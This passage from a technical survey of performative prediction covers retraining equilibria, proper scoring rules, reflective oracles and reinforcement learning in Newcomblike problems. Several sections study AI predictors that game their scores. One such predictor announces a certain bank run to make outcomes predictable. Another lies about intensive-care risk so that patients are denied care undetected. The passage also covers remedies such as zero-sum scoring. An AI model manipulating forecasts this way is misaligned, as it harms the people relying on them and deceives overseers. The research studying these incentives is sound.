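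Retraining settled within a few rounds for small values of ε, although only the smallest, 0.01, met the theorem's condition. It diverged for large values. In a version with just two features, both open to manipulation, retraining ended close to the optimal model when ε was small and oscillated when ε was large.

The simulation suggests that the condition is stricter than necessary for realistic data, since retraining can converge even when the condition is far from being met. It is weak evidence about real borrowers because a formula generates their reactions. It also doesn't show which stable model retraining would reach if there were several. Where the theorem applies, there is only one, so the starting point affects only how long retraining takes.

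### How bad a stable model can be

Perdomo and colleagues also proved that every stable model lies close to every optimal one if the loss is strongly convex and does not change too fast with the data. If L is the greatest rate at which the loss changes as a data point moves, the distance between them is at most

2Lε/γ.

Miller and colleagues show that this bound can be too loose to be informative. In their example, deploying θ makes every data point equal to εθ, and the loss is −βθz + γθ²/2. Take β = γ = 1, ε = 0.75, and parameters between −1 and 1. Each round of retraining multiplies θ by 0.75, so θ converges to 0, as the theorem predicts. However, the performative risk is −0.25θ², which is highest at 0 and lowest at −1 and 1, so retraining converges to the worst available model. The bound allows the best model to be up to 1.5 away from the stable one, but no available model is more than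 1 away.

Miller and colleagues compare stable models to echo chambers, in which people hear their own opinions repeated and take this as confirmation. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner make the comparison precise. An organisation can check that a model is stable using only data collected under current conditions, by fitting the best model to them and seeing whether it improves on the model in use. To check that the model is optimal, it would also need to know what data other models would have produced, which it generally can't learn from the data it has.

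### Several stable forecasts

Stable models may exist even when the convergence condition fails. Perdomo and colleagues proved that there is at least one if the parameters lie in a closed and bounded region, the loss is convex and continuous, and the data respond with some finite sensitivity, but their result doesn't limit how many there can be.

The bandwagon curve from the election example, R(q) = 3q² − 2q³, has three fixed points. Suppose a school publishes a forecast q of the probability that a typical pupil will pass an exam. A high forecast encourages pupils to study and a low one leads them to give up, so they pass with probability R(q). Last year's pass rate is the forecast that minimizes squared error on last year's data, so retraining replaces q with R(q).

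| Round | Forecast, starting at 0.4 | Forecast, starting at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.352 | 0.648 |
| 2 | 0.284 | 0.716 |
| 3 | 0.197 | 0.803 |
| 4 | 0.101 | 0.899 |
| 5 | 0.028 | 0.972 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.998 |

The three forecasts that come true, 0, 0.5 and 1, are all performatively stable, but retraining moves forecasts away from 0.5 because the curve's slope, 6q(1 − q), reaches 1.5 there. For squared error γ/β is 1, so a sensitivity of 1.5 is too high for the theorem to apply. The slope is less than 1 below 0.21 and above 0.79, and in each range retraining behaves as the theorem describes.

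Updating more cautiously, by moving only a tenth of the way towards the latest pass rate each year, would slow the process but leave the border at 0.5. Chance matters more than the speed of updating. If the school starts at exactly 0.5 and observes 100 pupils, the pass rate it records will typically be off by about 0.05, and retraining multiplies that error by nearly 1.5 in the next round. Chance variation in the first year can therefore determine whether later pupils pass or fail.

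The performative risk of a forecast is q² + R(q)(1 − 2q). It reaches its maximum of 0.25 at the middle forecast and is zero at both ends. A school's model is therefore perfect whether its pupils all fail as predicted or all pass as predicted. Pupils and parents would care a great deal which outcome they got, but neither stability nor accuracy distinguishes the two. In the matching-predictor problem, the two equilibria can at least be ranked by the agent's own payoffs, 90 against 59, but a predictor that only minimizes its error has no such ranking here.

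### Which equilibrium the starting model leads to

Dong, Zhang and Ratliff (2021), in *Approximate Regions of Attraction in Learning with Decision-Dependent Distributions*, study a similar example. Their curve also runs from 0 to 1 but rises much earlier, and both ends are again stable and optimal. The border lies at about 0.23, so a forecaster who starts at even odds ends at 1. The number of equilibria and their accuracy are the same as for the school, but the different shape of the curve changes the share of starting points that lead to each end.

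For more complicated models, nobody can find the border by inspection. Dong and colleagues therefore look for a region around each local optimum where a learner that starts inside is sure to stay near that optimum. Their learner improves its model in small steps, following the part of the gradient that comes from fitting the current data better and ignoring the part that comes from changing the data. If it followed both parts, it would reduce the performative risk and, under mild conditions, reach a local optimum.

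Their main theorem treats the ignored part of the gradient as a disturbance. Suppose that, within a distance r of some local optimum, the performative risk exceeds its value at the optimum by between c₁ and c₂ times the squared distance from it. If the disturbance is small enough, a learner that starts within √(c₁/c₂) × r of the optimum ends up in a neighbourhood of it. If the disturbance also vanishes at the optimum, the learner reaches the optimum itself. A second theorem replaces the assumption about the risk's shape with the requirement that the ignored part of the gradient never pushes the learner towards higher risk.

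These results identify a safe zone inside each basin of attraction, but not the basin's full extent. Dong and colleagues also concede that their conditions may be hard to check in practice, because they depend on how the data would change under models that nobody has deployed.

*Which Echo Chamber?*, an earlier version of the work by Dong and Ratliff, contains a more troubling example. A company hires with a model trained on past applicants. Applicants belong to one of two groups, and their productivity doesn't depend on which. If group 1 makes up less than 30% of those hired, fewer of its members apply next time. If it makes up more than 30%, more of them apply, up to half of the pool.

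Dong and Ratliff ran this model twice, with 100 applicants a round and group 1 starting at 30% of the pool. The starting model favoured group 1 in one run and disfavoured it in the other.

After 300 rounds, both models evaluated applicants only on observed productivity, not group membership. Group 1 was still well represented in the pool after the favourable start but had dwindled after the unfavourable one. Someone who inspected only the final models would find them equally fair and would miss the difference in who still applies. The example departs slightly from the theory, because the pool depends on its own past as well as on the current model.

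The influence of the starting point can also disappear. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) proves that, if training is suitably normalised or regularised, even a small share of data that does not respond to the model can overcome strong performative effects. It also shows when a model trained on a mixture of real and model-generated data no longer depends on its starting point.

A change to the school example shows how this can happen. Suppose that a fifth of pupils never hear the forecast and pass 30% of the time. Retraining then replaces q with 0.8R(q) + 0.06, which has a single fixed point at about 0.07. Repeated retraining leads there from any starting forecast, even 1. Including these pupils therefore removes the dependence on history, but also the equilibrium in which nearly everyone passes.

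### Optimising the performative risk directly

Miller and colleagues argue that an organisation should anticipate how its model will change the data instead of retraining until nothing changes. This is difficult because the performative risk can have several valleys even when the ordinary loss has one. They prove that it has a single valley if ε is at most γ/(2β), half the limit for retraining, and the data meet a further condition. Roughly, a model halfway between two others must produce data no harder to predict than an even mixture of the data from those two.

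For some simple kinds of reaction the valley survives however strong the effect is. If deploying θ just adds a fixed multiple of θ to the data, an organisation can use a two-stage method:

1. It deploys a series of randomly chosen models and estimates from the results how far the data move with θ.
2. It uses this estimate to calculate the performative risk of models it has not deployed, and picks the one with the lowest.

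Miller and colleagues compared this two-stage method with two forms of gradual retraining, running each experiment 50 times. In a regression problem with weak effects (ε = 0.01), retraining came close to the optimum. With strong effects (ε = 100), retraining made no progress, while the two-stage method did as well as before. On the credit-scoring simulator, the two-stage method was more accurate than retraining even at ε = 0.0001. It needed a few thousand samples, while a method that searched by trial and error had not finished after a million. The comparison somewhat favours the two-stage method, because the simulated borrowers react in exactly the linear way it assumes.

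Direct optimisation doesn't solve the school's problem, because forecasts of 0 and 1 both have a performative risk of zero. Miller and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for undesirable data. If the school adds 0.1 for each failed exam, the total is 0.1 for a forecast of 0 and zero for a forecast of 1, so a forecast of 1 is the only optimum. The penalty doesn't affect retraining, because the school fits each new forecast to last year's results, in which the number of failures is already fixed. A school that starts at 0.4 therefore still ends with every pupil failing.

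Moving from the bad equilibrium to the good one also takes exploration. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a method by Jagadeesan and colleagues (2022) that uses a limit on sensitivity to decide which models are worth trying. Suppose the school forecasts 0, sees every pupil fail, and knows that the sensitivity is at most 1.5. It can infer that a forecast of 0.1 would produce a pass rate of at most 15%, but it can infer nothing about forecasts above two thirds. To learn that a forecast of 1 would come true, it would have to publish an optimistic forecast that all its data contradict.

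### Neural networks and randomised models

The convergence theorem requires a loss that is strongly convex in the parameters, and the loss of a neural network generally isn't. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, reports that Li and Wai proved, without assuming convexity, that gradual retraining reaches models whose loss has a small gradient on the data they produce. Such a model is approximately stable in that small adjustments would barely improve it, but a very different model might fit the same data much better.

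Experiments are more encouraging. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) retrained a network on a version of the credit-scoring task in which people replace their manipulable features with those of another person chosen at random. It interprets the stable network as one that has learned to rely less on those features. This is a mild test for selection, because the set-up does not make predictions self-fulfilling. The manipulation makes a feature less informative, so training favors relying on it less.

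Even with a well-behaved loss, finding a stable model can be hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) treats the task as computing a fixed point. Once εβ/γ is above 1 by a fixed margin, the task is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of problems that includes finding a Nash equilibrium, and no fast general method for solving them is known. A stable model may therefore exist with no practical way to find it.

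Farina and Perdomo avoid this obstacle by letting the learner choose at random among several models. They call a mixture of models stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produces. They use *no-regret* algorithms, which over time do about as well on average as the best single model in hindsight. After such an algorithm runs for T rounds, an equal mixture of all the models it deployed is nearly stable, because switching to a single model could lower the average loss by at most the algorithm's total regret divided by T. This holds however the data respond to the model, even if they change abruptly.

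In the case where retraining gave 0, 1, 0, 1, an equal mixture of 0 and 1 is always wrong. Its average squared error is 1, whereas a constant forecast of one half would have had an error of 0.25. Retraining on all the data so far, not just the latest round, gives 0, 1, 0.5, 0.667, 0.5, 0.6 and so on towards one half. The average error then approaches 0.25, which no constant forecast could improve on. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) covers convex losses, again with no restriction on how the data respond, and its method needs exponentially fewer deployments.

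Randomising ensures that an equilibrium exists but makes selecting one slightly harder. In the school example, any mixture of the forecasts 0 and 1 counts as stable. Each forecast comes true whenever the school publishes it, so the mixture has no error, while a single forecast applied to the combined data would have some. The definition therefore adds a range of equilibria to the original three.

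### Several predictors at once

Organisations often predict the same thing, and each one's model changes the data the others see. Narang, Faulkner and colleagues (2023), in *Multiplayer Performative Prediction*, give the example of colleges whose applicants tailor their profiles to all the admissions policies at once. They prove that under conditions like those for a single predictor, exactly one combination of models is stable and retraining leads to it. Each model in that combination best fits the current data. The combination need not be a Nash equilibrium, because a college that took account of its own effect on applicants might still gain by changing its policy.

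Predictors that react too strongly may not settle at all. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) models a group of predictors, such as hedge funds forecasting a price, whose combined forecasts push the outcome in the opposite direction. Each predictor spreads a total weight of 1 over several features and shifts weight towards those that would have reduced its error. The learning rate η sets the size of these shifts, and L measures the predictors' combined influence on the outcome.

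The model has only one stable combination under a mild condition on the features, and that combination is also optimal. The predictors converge to it if their learning rates are small enough. But Piliouras and Yu prove that with two features and a fixed learning rate shared by all predictors, their behaviour becomes chaotic once L is large enough. Chaotic here means that some starting points have paths that repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and then separate again. Since every new predictor adds to L, a market can become chaotic just by gaining predictors, even if their shared learning rate is small.

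In their simulation the stable weight on the first feature is 0.7. If p is the current weight, the next one is

p / (p + (1 − p) × exp(20η(1 + L)(p − 0.7))).

The simulated weight starts at 0.2. It converges to 0.7 with L = 14 and η = 0.001, and also with L = 1.4 and η = 0.05. With L = 14 and η = 0.05, it moves to 0.998, 0.838, 0.394, 0.985 and 0.472, and never settles. At that learning rate, the stable point stops attracting nearby weights once L passes about 8.5. The results are similar when the predictors estimate the gradient from small samples.

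The hedge funds fail because they overshoot their only equilibrium, which is as good as any outcome could be for them. They do so in the same way as the man in Death in Damascus who deliberates with too little caution. The school, by contrast, has two attracting equilibria, and its history determines which one it reaches. Smaller steps would bring a given group of funds to their equilibrium, but the school would still reach whichever equilibrium its first forecast favoured.

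## Predictors rewarded for accuracy and the outcomes they bring about

The school that retrains on last year's results gains nothing from its forecasts' influence, because those results are already fixed when it fits the next forecast. A more sophisticated predictor might work out how people would react to each forecast it could publish, and publish the one with the best expected score. Choosing forecasts this way gives it a reason to bring about some outcomes rather than others, even if its designers wanted only accuracy.

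### Scoring rules

A *scoring rule* turns a forecast and an outcome into a score. It is *proper* if forecasters can expect no other report to score better than reporting what they believe, and *strictly proper* if they can expect every other report to score worse. Squared error and the logarithmic rule are both strictly proper. The logarithmic rule, which developers commonly use to train language models, scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened.

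If an event has probability q and the forecaster reports p, the expected squared error is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p².

For a fixed probability q, the expected squared error is lowest when the forecast p equals q, where the error is q(1 − q). As with Bob's jump across the chasm, this error is largest at even odds and zero when the outcome is certain. Similarly, under any strictly proper scoring rule where higher scores are better, the expected score of an honest forecast is a convex function of q, so it is highest at one of the extremes. This does no harm while the forecaster can't affect q.

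### Why the best-scoring report can be false

Suppose that reporting a probability p makes an event happen with probability 0.3 + 0.5p. The only fixed point is p = 0.6. The expected squared error is 0.3 − 0.1p, so it keeps falling as the report rises, even past 0.6.

| Report | Actual probability | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
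| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The best report is 1, although the event then happens only 80% of the time. As with the biased coin, exaggerating improves the expected score because it makes the event easier to predict. Under the logarithmic rule, the penalty for false certainty has no limit, so the exaggeration is milder. The best report is about 0.82, and the event then has a probability of 0.71.

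Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that no strictly proper scoring rule removes the problem. For any such rule and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, they construct a reaction whose only fixed point is that probability, but for which some other report scores better. They also show that such cases are typical, since if one draws the reaction at random from a suitably smooth distribution, the best report has zero probability of being a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1.

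The error depends on how sensitive the actual probability is to the report. With squared error and two outcomes, the best report is off by at most half the sensitivity. In the example, the sensitivity is 0.5, so the error can be at most 0.25, and it is actually 0.2. If the sensitivity were 0.2 and the fixed point still 0.6, the best report would be 0.633 and the event would have a probability of 0.607.

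### Two outcomes and more than two

With only two outcomes, a designer who knows a limit on the sensitivity can make the error as small as desired. Let f(p) be the actual probability after report p, and G(p) the expected score of an honest forecaster when the probability is p. At the best report, unless it is 0 or 1, the cost of exaggerating slightly more must equal the gain from moving the outcome, which gives

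p − f(p) = f′(p) × G′(p) / G″(p).

The designer can't change f but can choose G. If G′(p) = exp(Kp), the last ratio is 1/K everywhere, and the error is at most the sensitivity divided by K. With K = 50, the best report in the example is 0.62, and the event happens 61% of the time.

This rule has very uneven stakes. With K = 50, a small misreport lowers the expected score about 4,000 times as much when the true probability is 2/3 as when it is 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every rule with a comparable guarantee has stakes that vary exponentially. A model trained on such a rule might learn to forecast well only where the stakes are high, so the result is more useful for showing that such a guarantee is possible than as a practical design.

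No scoring rule offers this guarantee when there are three or more outcomes. The forecaster can then move its report "sideways", through forecasts that would all earn the same score if they were honest. The proof constructs a world in which moving sideways shifts the actual probabilities towards a more predictable distribution, and the forecaster gains more from this shift than it loses by misreporting. The error a designer must tolerate shrinks only in proportion to the sensitivity.

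Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts over five outcomes, scored by squared error, with 1,000 randomly generated linear reactions to the forecast. In the 948 runs that finished in time, the best report was on average a straight-line distance of 0.10 from the actual distribution and 0.15 from the fixed point. The error depended more on how far the fixed point was from equal probabilities for all five outcomes than on how strongly the forecast influenced events. The simulation shows that sizeable errors can arise without a specially constructed case, although real audiences don't react in randomly chosen linear ways.

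### Choosing among several prophecies

The incentive matters more when several forecasts would come true. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI reports p, the probability of a run is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

| Reported probability of a run | Actual probability | Expected squared error |
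|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.082 | 0.078 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.054 |

The fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Because the honest score is convex, a fixed point between two others can never score best among them, which rules out 0.6. The other two tie on squared error, although depositors would much prefer 0.1. If the AI can also make false reports, its best option is to announce that a run is certain, which makes one almost 95% likely.

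The exponential rule also selects among fixed points, but it always favours the one at which the event is most likely. A designer could use this by asking for the probability that there will be *no* run, and the best report would then be close to 0.9. But someone must first decide which outcome is good and word the question accordingly, and the method works only when there are two possible outcomes.

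The online post *predictors as agents* applies the same reasoning to a powerful model that forecasts events in the laboratory where it runs. Bob suspects that his colleague Alice is plotting against him and consults the model. If it predicts that Alice will denounce him, he spreads rumours about her and she does. If it predicts that she will support him, he makes peace and she supports him. The post argues that the model will output the prophecy whose outcome is easier to predict. Abram Demski's story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) made the same worry familiar in AI safety. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the extreme case that dead people are more predictable than living ones.

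### Whether training produces such a predictor

The post's author later retracted the argument. Suppose the model outputs prophecy A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and people always make the prophecy come true. A then happens 70% of the time, which matches the model's probabilities, so training the model to match what happens doesn't shift it towards B, even if B is easier to forecast in detail. Training only improves its forecasts of the details of each. The author still expected the model to assign more probability to prophecies that are simpler for it, but as a by-product of how it learns rather than through a search for predictable outcomes.

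The discussion below the post traces the disagreement to the learning algorithm. An algorithm that tries many random settings of the model and keeps the one with the best total score would select for self-fulfilling predictions that improve the score, but gradient descent would not necessarily do so, because it makes small local corrections. One commenter described a procedure that repeatedly simulates what would happen under the current forecast and moves the forecast 1% of the way towards the result. The commenter's example has two stable fixed points, and the procedure ends at the one with the worse expected score because it started on that side.

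This makes the danger conditional, but the condition isn't far-fetched. Hudson lists several ways a predictor could come to exploit its influence without anyone training it to do so. It might learn to search internally for the forecast with the highest expected score. Developers or customers might keep whichever of several models has the best record, which selects for total score even if each model learned by gradient descent. A model trained only on historical data might pursue accuracy in a new way once its forecasts start to affect events.

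### Reflective oracles

A predictor that doesn't compare scores still has to choose one forecast, and consistency alone may not determine which. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) introduced a precise version of this problem, using oracles that let programs reason about one another. If two programs try to predict each other by running each other's code, neither ever finishes. If a program could predict itself perfectly, one could write a program that predicts its own output and then returns the opposite, which is a contradiction.

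The oracle answers questions of the form "does program M return 1 with a probability greater than t?", where M may itself consult the oracle. If P(M) is the probability that M returns 1, the oracle must follow these rules:

- If P(M) > t, it answers 1.
- If P(M) < t, it answers 0.
- If P(M) = t, it may answer at random, with any probabilities.

Fallenstein and colleagues proved that an oracle satisfying these rules for every such program exists. For example, a "liar" program queries the oracle on whether the program will return 1 with a probability above one half, then returns the opposite of the answer. Neither definite answer is consistent. But if the oracle answers 1 half the time, the program also returns 1 half the time. Its probability then equals the threshold, so the third rule applies and permits the random answer. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes how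 a program can also narrow down the probability itself by querying several thresholds in turn.

Suppose the program instead returns the oracle's answer rather than the opposite. Let x be the probability that the oracle answers 1, which is now also the probability that the program returns 1. If x is above one half, the first rule requires x = 1. If x is below one half, the second requires x = 0. If x is exactly one half, the third allows it. So there are three consistent oracles, with x = 0, ½ and 1, and nothing in the definition selects one of them. Adding a rule that the oracle must minimise its expected logarithmic loss would exclude ½, but 0 and 1 would still tie.

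Games allow the same freedom. Fallenstein and colleagues build players that follow CDT by asking the oracle which of two acts has the higher expected utility. These players always play a Nash equilibrium, and for every Nash equilibrium, some reflective oracle leads them to it. When Ann and Bob choose a restaurant, one oracle sends both to the Indian restaurant and another sends both to the French one. They coordinate only because they consult the same oracle. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) notes that a program that keeps revising its answers can approximate some reflective oracles, but says it is hard to see what would justify assuming that all players share one. Reflective oracles guarantee that a consistent prediction exists, but when there are several, the choice of oracle determines which one holds.

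### Training that ignores the forecast's influence

The most direct remedy is to remove the reward for influence. The predictor then moves its report p towards the resulting probability f(p) without counting the report's effect on that probability, as does the learner that Dong and colleagues study. A report that this training leaves unchanged is performatively stable, and under a strictly proper rule the stable reports are exactly the fixed points of f. In the first example, this training leads to a report of 0.6 instead of 1.

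Oesterheld and colleagues make the resemblance between stability and ratifiability precise. If a predictor follows CDT and treats its report only as evidence about the probability of the event, its ratifiable reports are the fixed points. They also show that prediction markets settle close to a fixed point if each trader has little influence on the price.

In the bank example, this training moves a report that starts at 0.5 down to 0.1, and one that starts at 0.7 up to 0.9. The predictor no longer steers towards a run to improve its score, but its starting point can still lead it to one. Oesterheld and colleagues consider this safer because the reports are honest and the predictor doesn't optimise its choice of fixed point for any goal. This is an improvement, but depositors are unlikely to want an arbitrary starting value to determine whether their bank fails. The remedy also assumes that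 a model trained to ignore its influence will keep doing so after deployment, which the training objective can't guarantee.

Another option is to hide the forecasts used in training until the events are over, so that the predictor learns to predict what would happen if nobody read its forecast. Its forecasts can then be wrong when they are published. For example, a published stock-price forecast changes what traders do, and the predictor hasn't been trained to account for that. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that people who ask a question intend to read the answer, so a forecast that assumes they won't read it describes the wrong situation.

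Scientist AI, a proposal for powerful predictors with no goals of their own, makes a similar rule central to training. *AI Safety* (2026) calls it consequence-invariant training. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), which sets out the formal argument, specifies that the effects of a deployed prediction never serve as a reward. It argues that a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, that such patterns are rare at the start of training, and that training does not directly encourage them. The conclusion depends on assumptions about how rare these patterns are and how training proceeds. It also covers only goals that arise inside the predictor, so people could still build the predictor into a system that pursues goals.

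Heitzig points out that even a predictor without goals must choose when several answers would come true, and that a capable system could learn to exploit this choice. He proposes that it report a set of probabilities, chosen by a rule fixed in advance. The set must be the smallest one that contains the resulting probability no matter which part of the set readers act on. If the answers are intervals and readers' reactions are suitably monotone, the interval runs from the probability with no forecast to the fixed point that repeated questioning would reach from there.

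If the bank would have a 30% chance of a run without any forecast, the answer would be the interval from 0.1 to 0.3. If the chance were 70%, it would be the interval from 0.7 to 0.9. The predictor no longer has a choice, but the answer still depends on a starting point. In the first case, readers would not learn that a forecast of 0.9 would also come true. Heitzig recognises this and offers a variant that includes every fixed point. For the bank, that interval would have to stretch from 0.1 to 0.9, which favours neither forecast but gives depositors very little information.

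### Making predictors compete

Hudson observes that a forecast affects events through what people do in response. A decision-maker could therefore ask for a forecast of what would happen under each available action, and then choose one. Once the action is specified, the forecast has no further influence on the outcome.

However, a predictor can still influence which action people choose. In Hudson's example, an intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. Some patients have a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. No forecast for these patients is correct, because any forecast above 70% leads to extra care and a 20% risk, while any other forecast leads to no extra care and a 90% risk. The best-scoring forecast is 70%, the highest that still denies them extra care.

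Conditional forecasts don't solve this by themselves. If the predictor honestly reports a risk of 90% without extra care and 20% with it, the unit provides the care, and the predictor's expected squared error is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If it claims that the risk *with* care is 95%, the unit withholds care. The predictor is then scored only on its accurate forecast of 90%, for an expected error of 0.09, and nobody discovers the lie. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that with a single predictor, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike lets a decision-maker always take the best action.

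Hudson's solution uses at least two predictors and gives each its own score minus the average score of the others. A more predictable outcome raises all their scores equally, so the gains cancel and no predictor benefits from steering the decision. Each predictor still does best by accurately predicting the outcome of whichever action the decision-maker takes.

The decision-maker also needs a suitable rule for combining forecasts, such as judging each action by the most favourable forecast any predictor makes for it. Suppose both predictors claim a 95% risk with care, so their relative scores are zero. If one switches to the honest 20%, the unit provides care. The honest predictor's expected error is then 0.16 and its rival's is 0.72, so switching improves its relative score. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the action it would choose if it knew the truth,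 and that among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules can achieve this. This suggests that developers are unlikely to get this kind of honesty by accident.

Hudson tested the idea on small models, using decisions with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training deliberately let the models profit from influencing the decision. Models scored individually became very accurate about the actions the decision-maker took but less accurate about the rest, and the decision-maker's payoff levelled off. With zero-sum scoring, accuracy across all actions and the decision-maker's payoff both kept rising. Zero-sum training also corrected models that had already learned to manipulate. The version that compared two slightly different forecasts from the same model corrected them faster than removing the reward for influence did. These were toy decisions, so the experiments support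 the mechanism but do not test it on a capable forecaster.

The newspaper could use this method by treating each forecast it might print as an action and asking two competing predictors how likely a run would be after each. The editors would learn that forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 would both be accurate if printed, and could print 0.1. They would also learn that printing 0.01 would reduce the risk to about 8%, so even with honest predictors they would be tempted to mislead their readers. But the editors would choose among the equilibria, and they can take the depositors into account.

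Hudson's guarantee assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities. Suppose one predictor in the hospital example knows nothing and always reports 50%, and the unit averages the two forecasts, a rule that also works when both predictors are fully informed. If the informed predictor is honest, the unit provides care and the predictor beats its rival by 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09. If it instead claims a 95% risk with care, the average risk is 72.5% with care and 70% without, so the unit withholds care and the predictor wins by 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16. The informed predictor again gains by manipulating the decision, because a more predictable outcome now improves only its own score.

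The actions must also be specific, or a prediction can influence how the decision-maker carries them out. Hudson imagines a diner who asks a predictor about restaurants but not dishes. The predictor could forecast that the diner won't enjoy the meal, leading them to order something cheap that they don't enjoy. More specific options reduce this influence, and Hudson shows that the number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of options. The predictor has less incentive to be honest about actions the decision-maker doesn't take, unless the decision-maker sometimes chooses at random among the acceptable ones.

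## What reinforcement learners and language models settle into

People can react to an agent's habits as well as to its published forecasts. If a self-driving car always gives way, other drivers learn this and cut in front of it more often. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* that an ordinary experiment could miss this effect. Suppose the developers chose at random each morning between a careful and an aggressive driving style. Other drivers wouldn't know which style the car was using, so they would treat it the same every day. Careful driving would then do better in the experiment than it would if the car always drove carefully.

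### When rewards depend on the policy

*Reinforcement learning* trains an agent by rewarding it for what it does. The agent's *policy* gives the probability of each action in each situation. Standard theory assumes that rewards depend only on the situation and the action. Bell and colleagues let rewards also depend on the policy, and call such a problem a *Newcomblike decision process*. In their examples, a predictor knows the agent's probabilities but can't foresee the outcome of any particular random choice. They consider this realistic for AI systems, because someone with a program's source code may know its probabilities.

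Bell and colleagues study *value-based* learners, which estimate the future reward from each action, called its Q-value, and favour the actions with the highest estimates. An *ε-greedy* learner takes the action with the highest Q-value, except that with a small probability ε it tries something else. A *softmax* learner gives every action some probability, and actions with higher Q-values get more. Both usually explore less as they learn.

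The main theorem concerns learners that eventually almost always take an action with the highest Q-value, and whose Q-values become accurate if their policy converges. Such a learner can converge only to a *strongly ratifiable* policy, one that takes only actions with the highest expected reward given that the agent follows that policy. If another action had a higher expected reward under the final policy, the Q-values would eventually reflect this and the learner would change its behaviour. Philosophers call this condition ratifiability, with the policy as the decision and the sampled action as the act. Common learning algorithms therefore satisfy it if they converge, even though they weren't designed to.

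In one version of Newcomb's problem, taking one box pays 10 if the box is full, and taking both pays 5 more whatever the box contains. If p is the policy's probability of taking one box, the box is full with probability p. Taking one box is then worth 10p on average and taking both is worth 10p + 5, so the policy earns 5 + 5p on average. The best policy always takes one box and earns 10. But the only strongly ratifiable policy always takes both and earns 5, so a learner that converges earns half as much as the best policy.

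This result requires continued exploration. A learner that stops exploring can settle on any *weakly ratifiable* policy, which means only that the actions it still takes are equally good. Every policy that always takes the same action qualifies, including one-boxing. A learner that settles on one-boxing could earn the full 10 because it never finds out that taking both boxes would give a higher reward.

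The result also depends on what the predictor predicts. Bell and colleagues note that if it predicts the action itself with fixed accuracy, the problem becomes an ordinary one where each action has its own average reward. A value-based learner then learns to take one box. The earlier *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) tested unmodified learners on versions of Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma, and they learned the acts with the highest expected utility. The same algorithm can therefore behave like a causal or an evidential agent, depending on the problem.

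### Which policy a learner reaches

A decision problem can have several strongly ratifiable policies. Bell and colleagues give the example of a coordination game with Hi-Lo's payoffs, played against an opponent who uses the learner's own policy. If the policy chooses High with probability p, then High is worth 2p and Low is worth 1 − p. Always choosing High, always choosing Low, and choosing High one third of the time are all strongly ratifiable. The theorem doesn't determine which one a learner will reach.

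The matching-predictor problem works the same way if the predictor responds to the policy. Each action's true Q-value is then the value CDT gives it when the agent's credence that it will do A equals the policy's probability of doing A. The strongly ratifiable policies are therefore the three familiar equilibria.

Many learners begin by acting at random, so they start at even odds. In the coordination game, such a learner measures a reward of 1 for High and 0.5 for Low, and moves towards the better equilibrium. In the matching-predictor problem, it measures 50 for A and 55 for B, so it moves towards B. Once it nearly always does B, its occasional experiments with A only confirm its choice, and it ends at the worse equilibrium. The initial rate of exploration therefore has the same role as the starting act credence in Skyrms's model. If the predictor instead foresaw each action, the learner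 would measure 90 for A and 59 for B from the beginning.

A learner could avoid this trap by estimating the value of whole policies. Bell and colleagues cite earlier results that such learners converge to the policy with the highest evidential expected utility among those they consider. In the matching-predictor problem, that policy is to always do A. The learner would have to keep to each policy long enough for the predictor to respond, which may be impractical outside a simulation. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) also cites Bell and colleagues' findings as a reason to evaluate policies more directly. It implements an agent for small Newcomb-like problems that plans for whichever of a set of possible models gives the lowest expected reward.

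### Learners that never settle

Bell and colleagues prove that a strongly ratifiable policy always exists if rewards and the agent's next situation depend continuously on the policy, but learners may be unable to reach it. In their version of Death in Damascus, a man chooses between two cities, survival is worth 10, and Death knows the probability that he will choose each city. The only strongly ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, which is also the best policy and earns 5 on average. An ε-greedy learner can't converge to this policy because the learner always gives one city nearly all the probability.

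Switching between cities doesn't help this learner. Death can foresee which city it will favour each day, so its average reward stays close to zero even if it spends half its days in each. Someone who saw only how often it chose each city over the long run might mistake its behaviour for the optimal policy.

If a learner's policy becomes almost deterministic at each step and its action frequencies converge, every action with a positive long-run frequency must yield the same reward when the agent is certain to take it. Going to either city with certainty yields zero, so the learner can keep visiting both. In the matching-predictor problem, choosing A with certainty yields more than choosing B with certainty, so such a learner can't divide its time between them in stable proportions.

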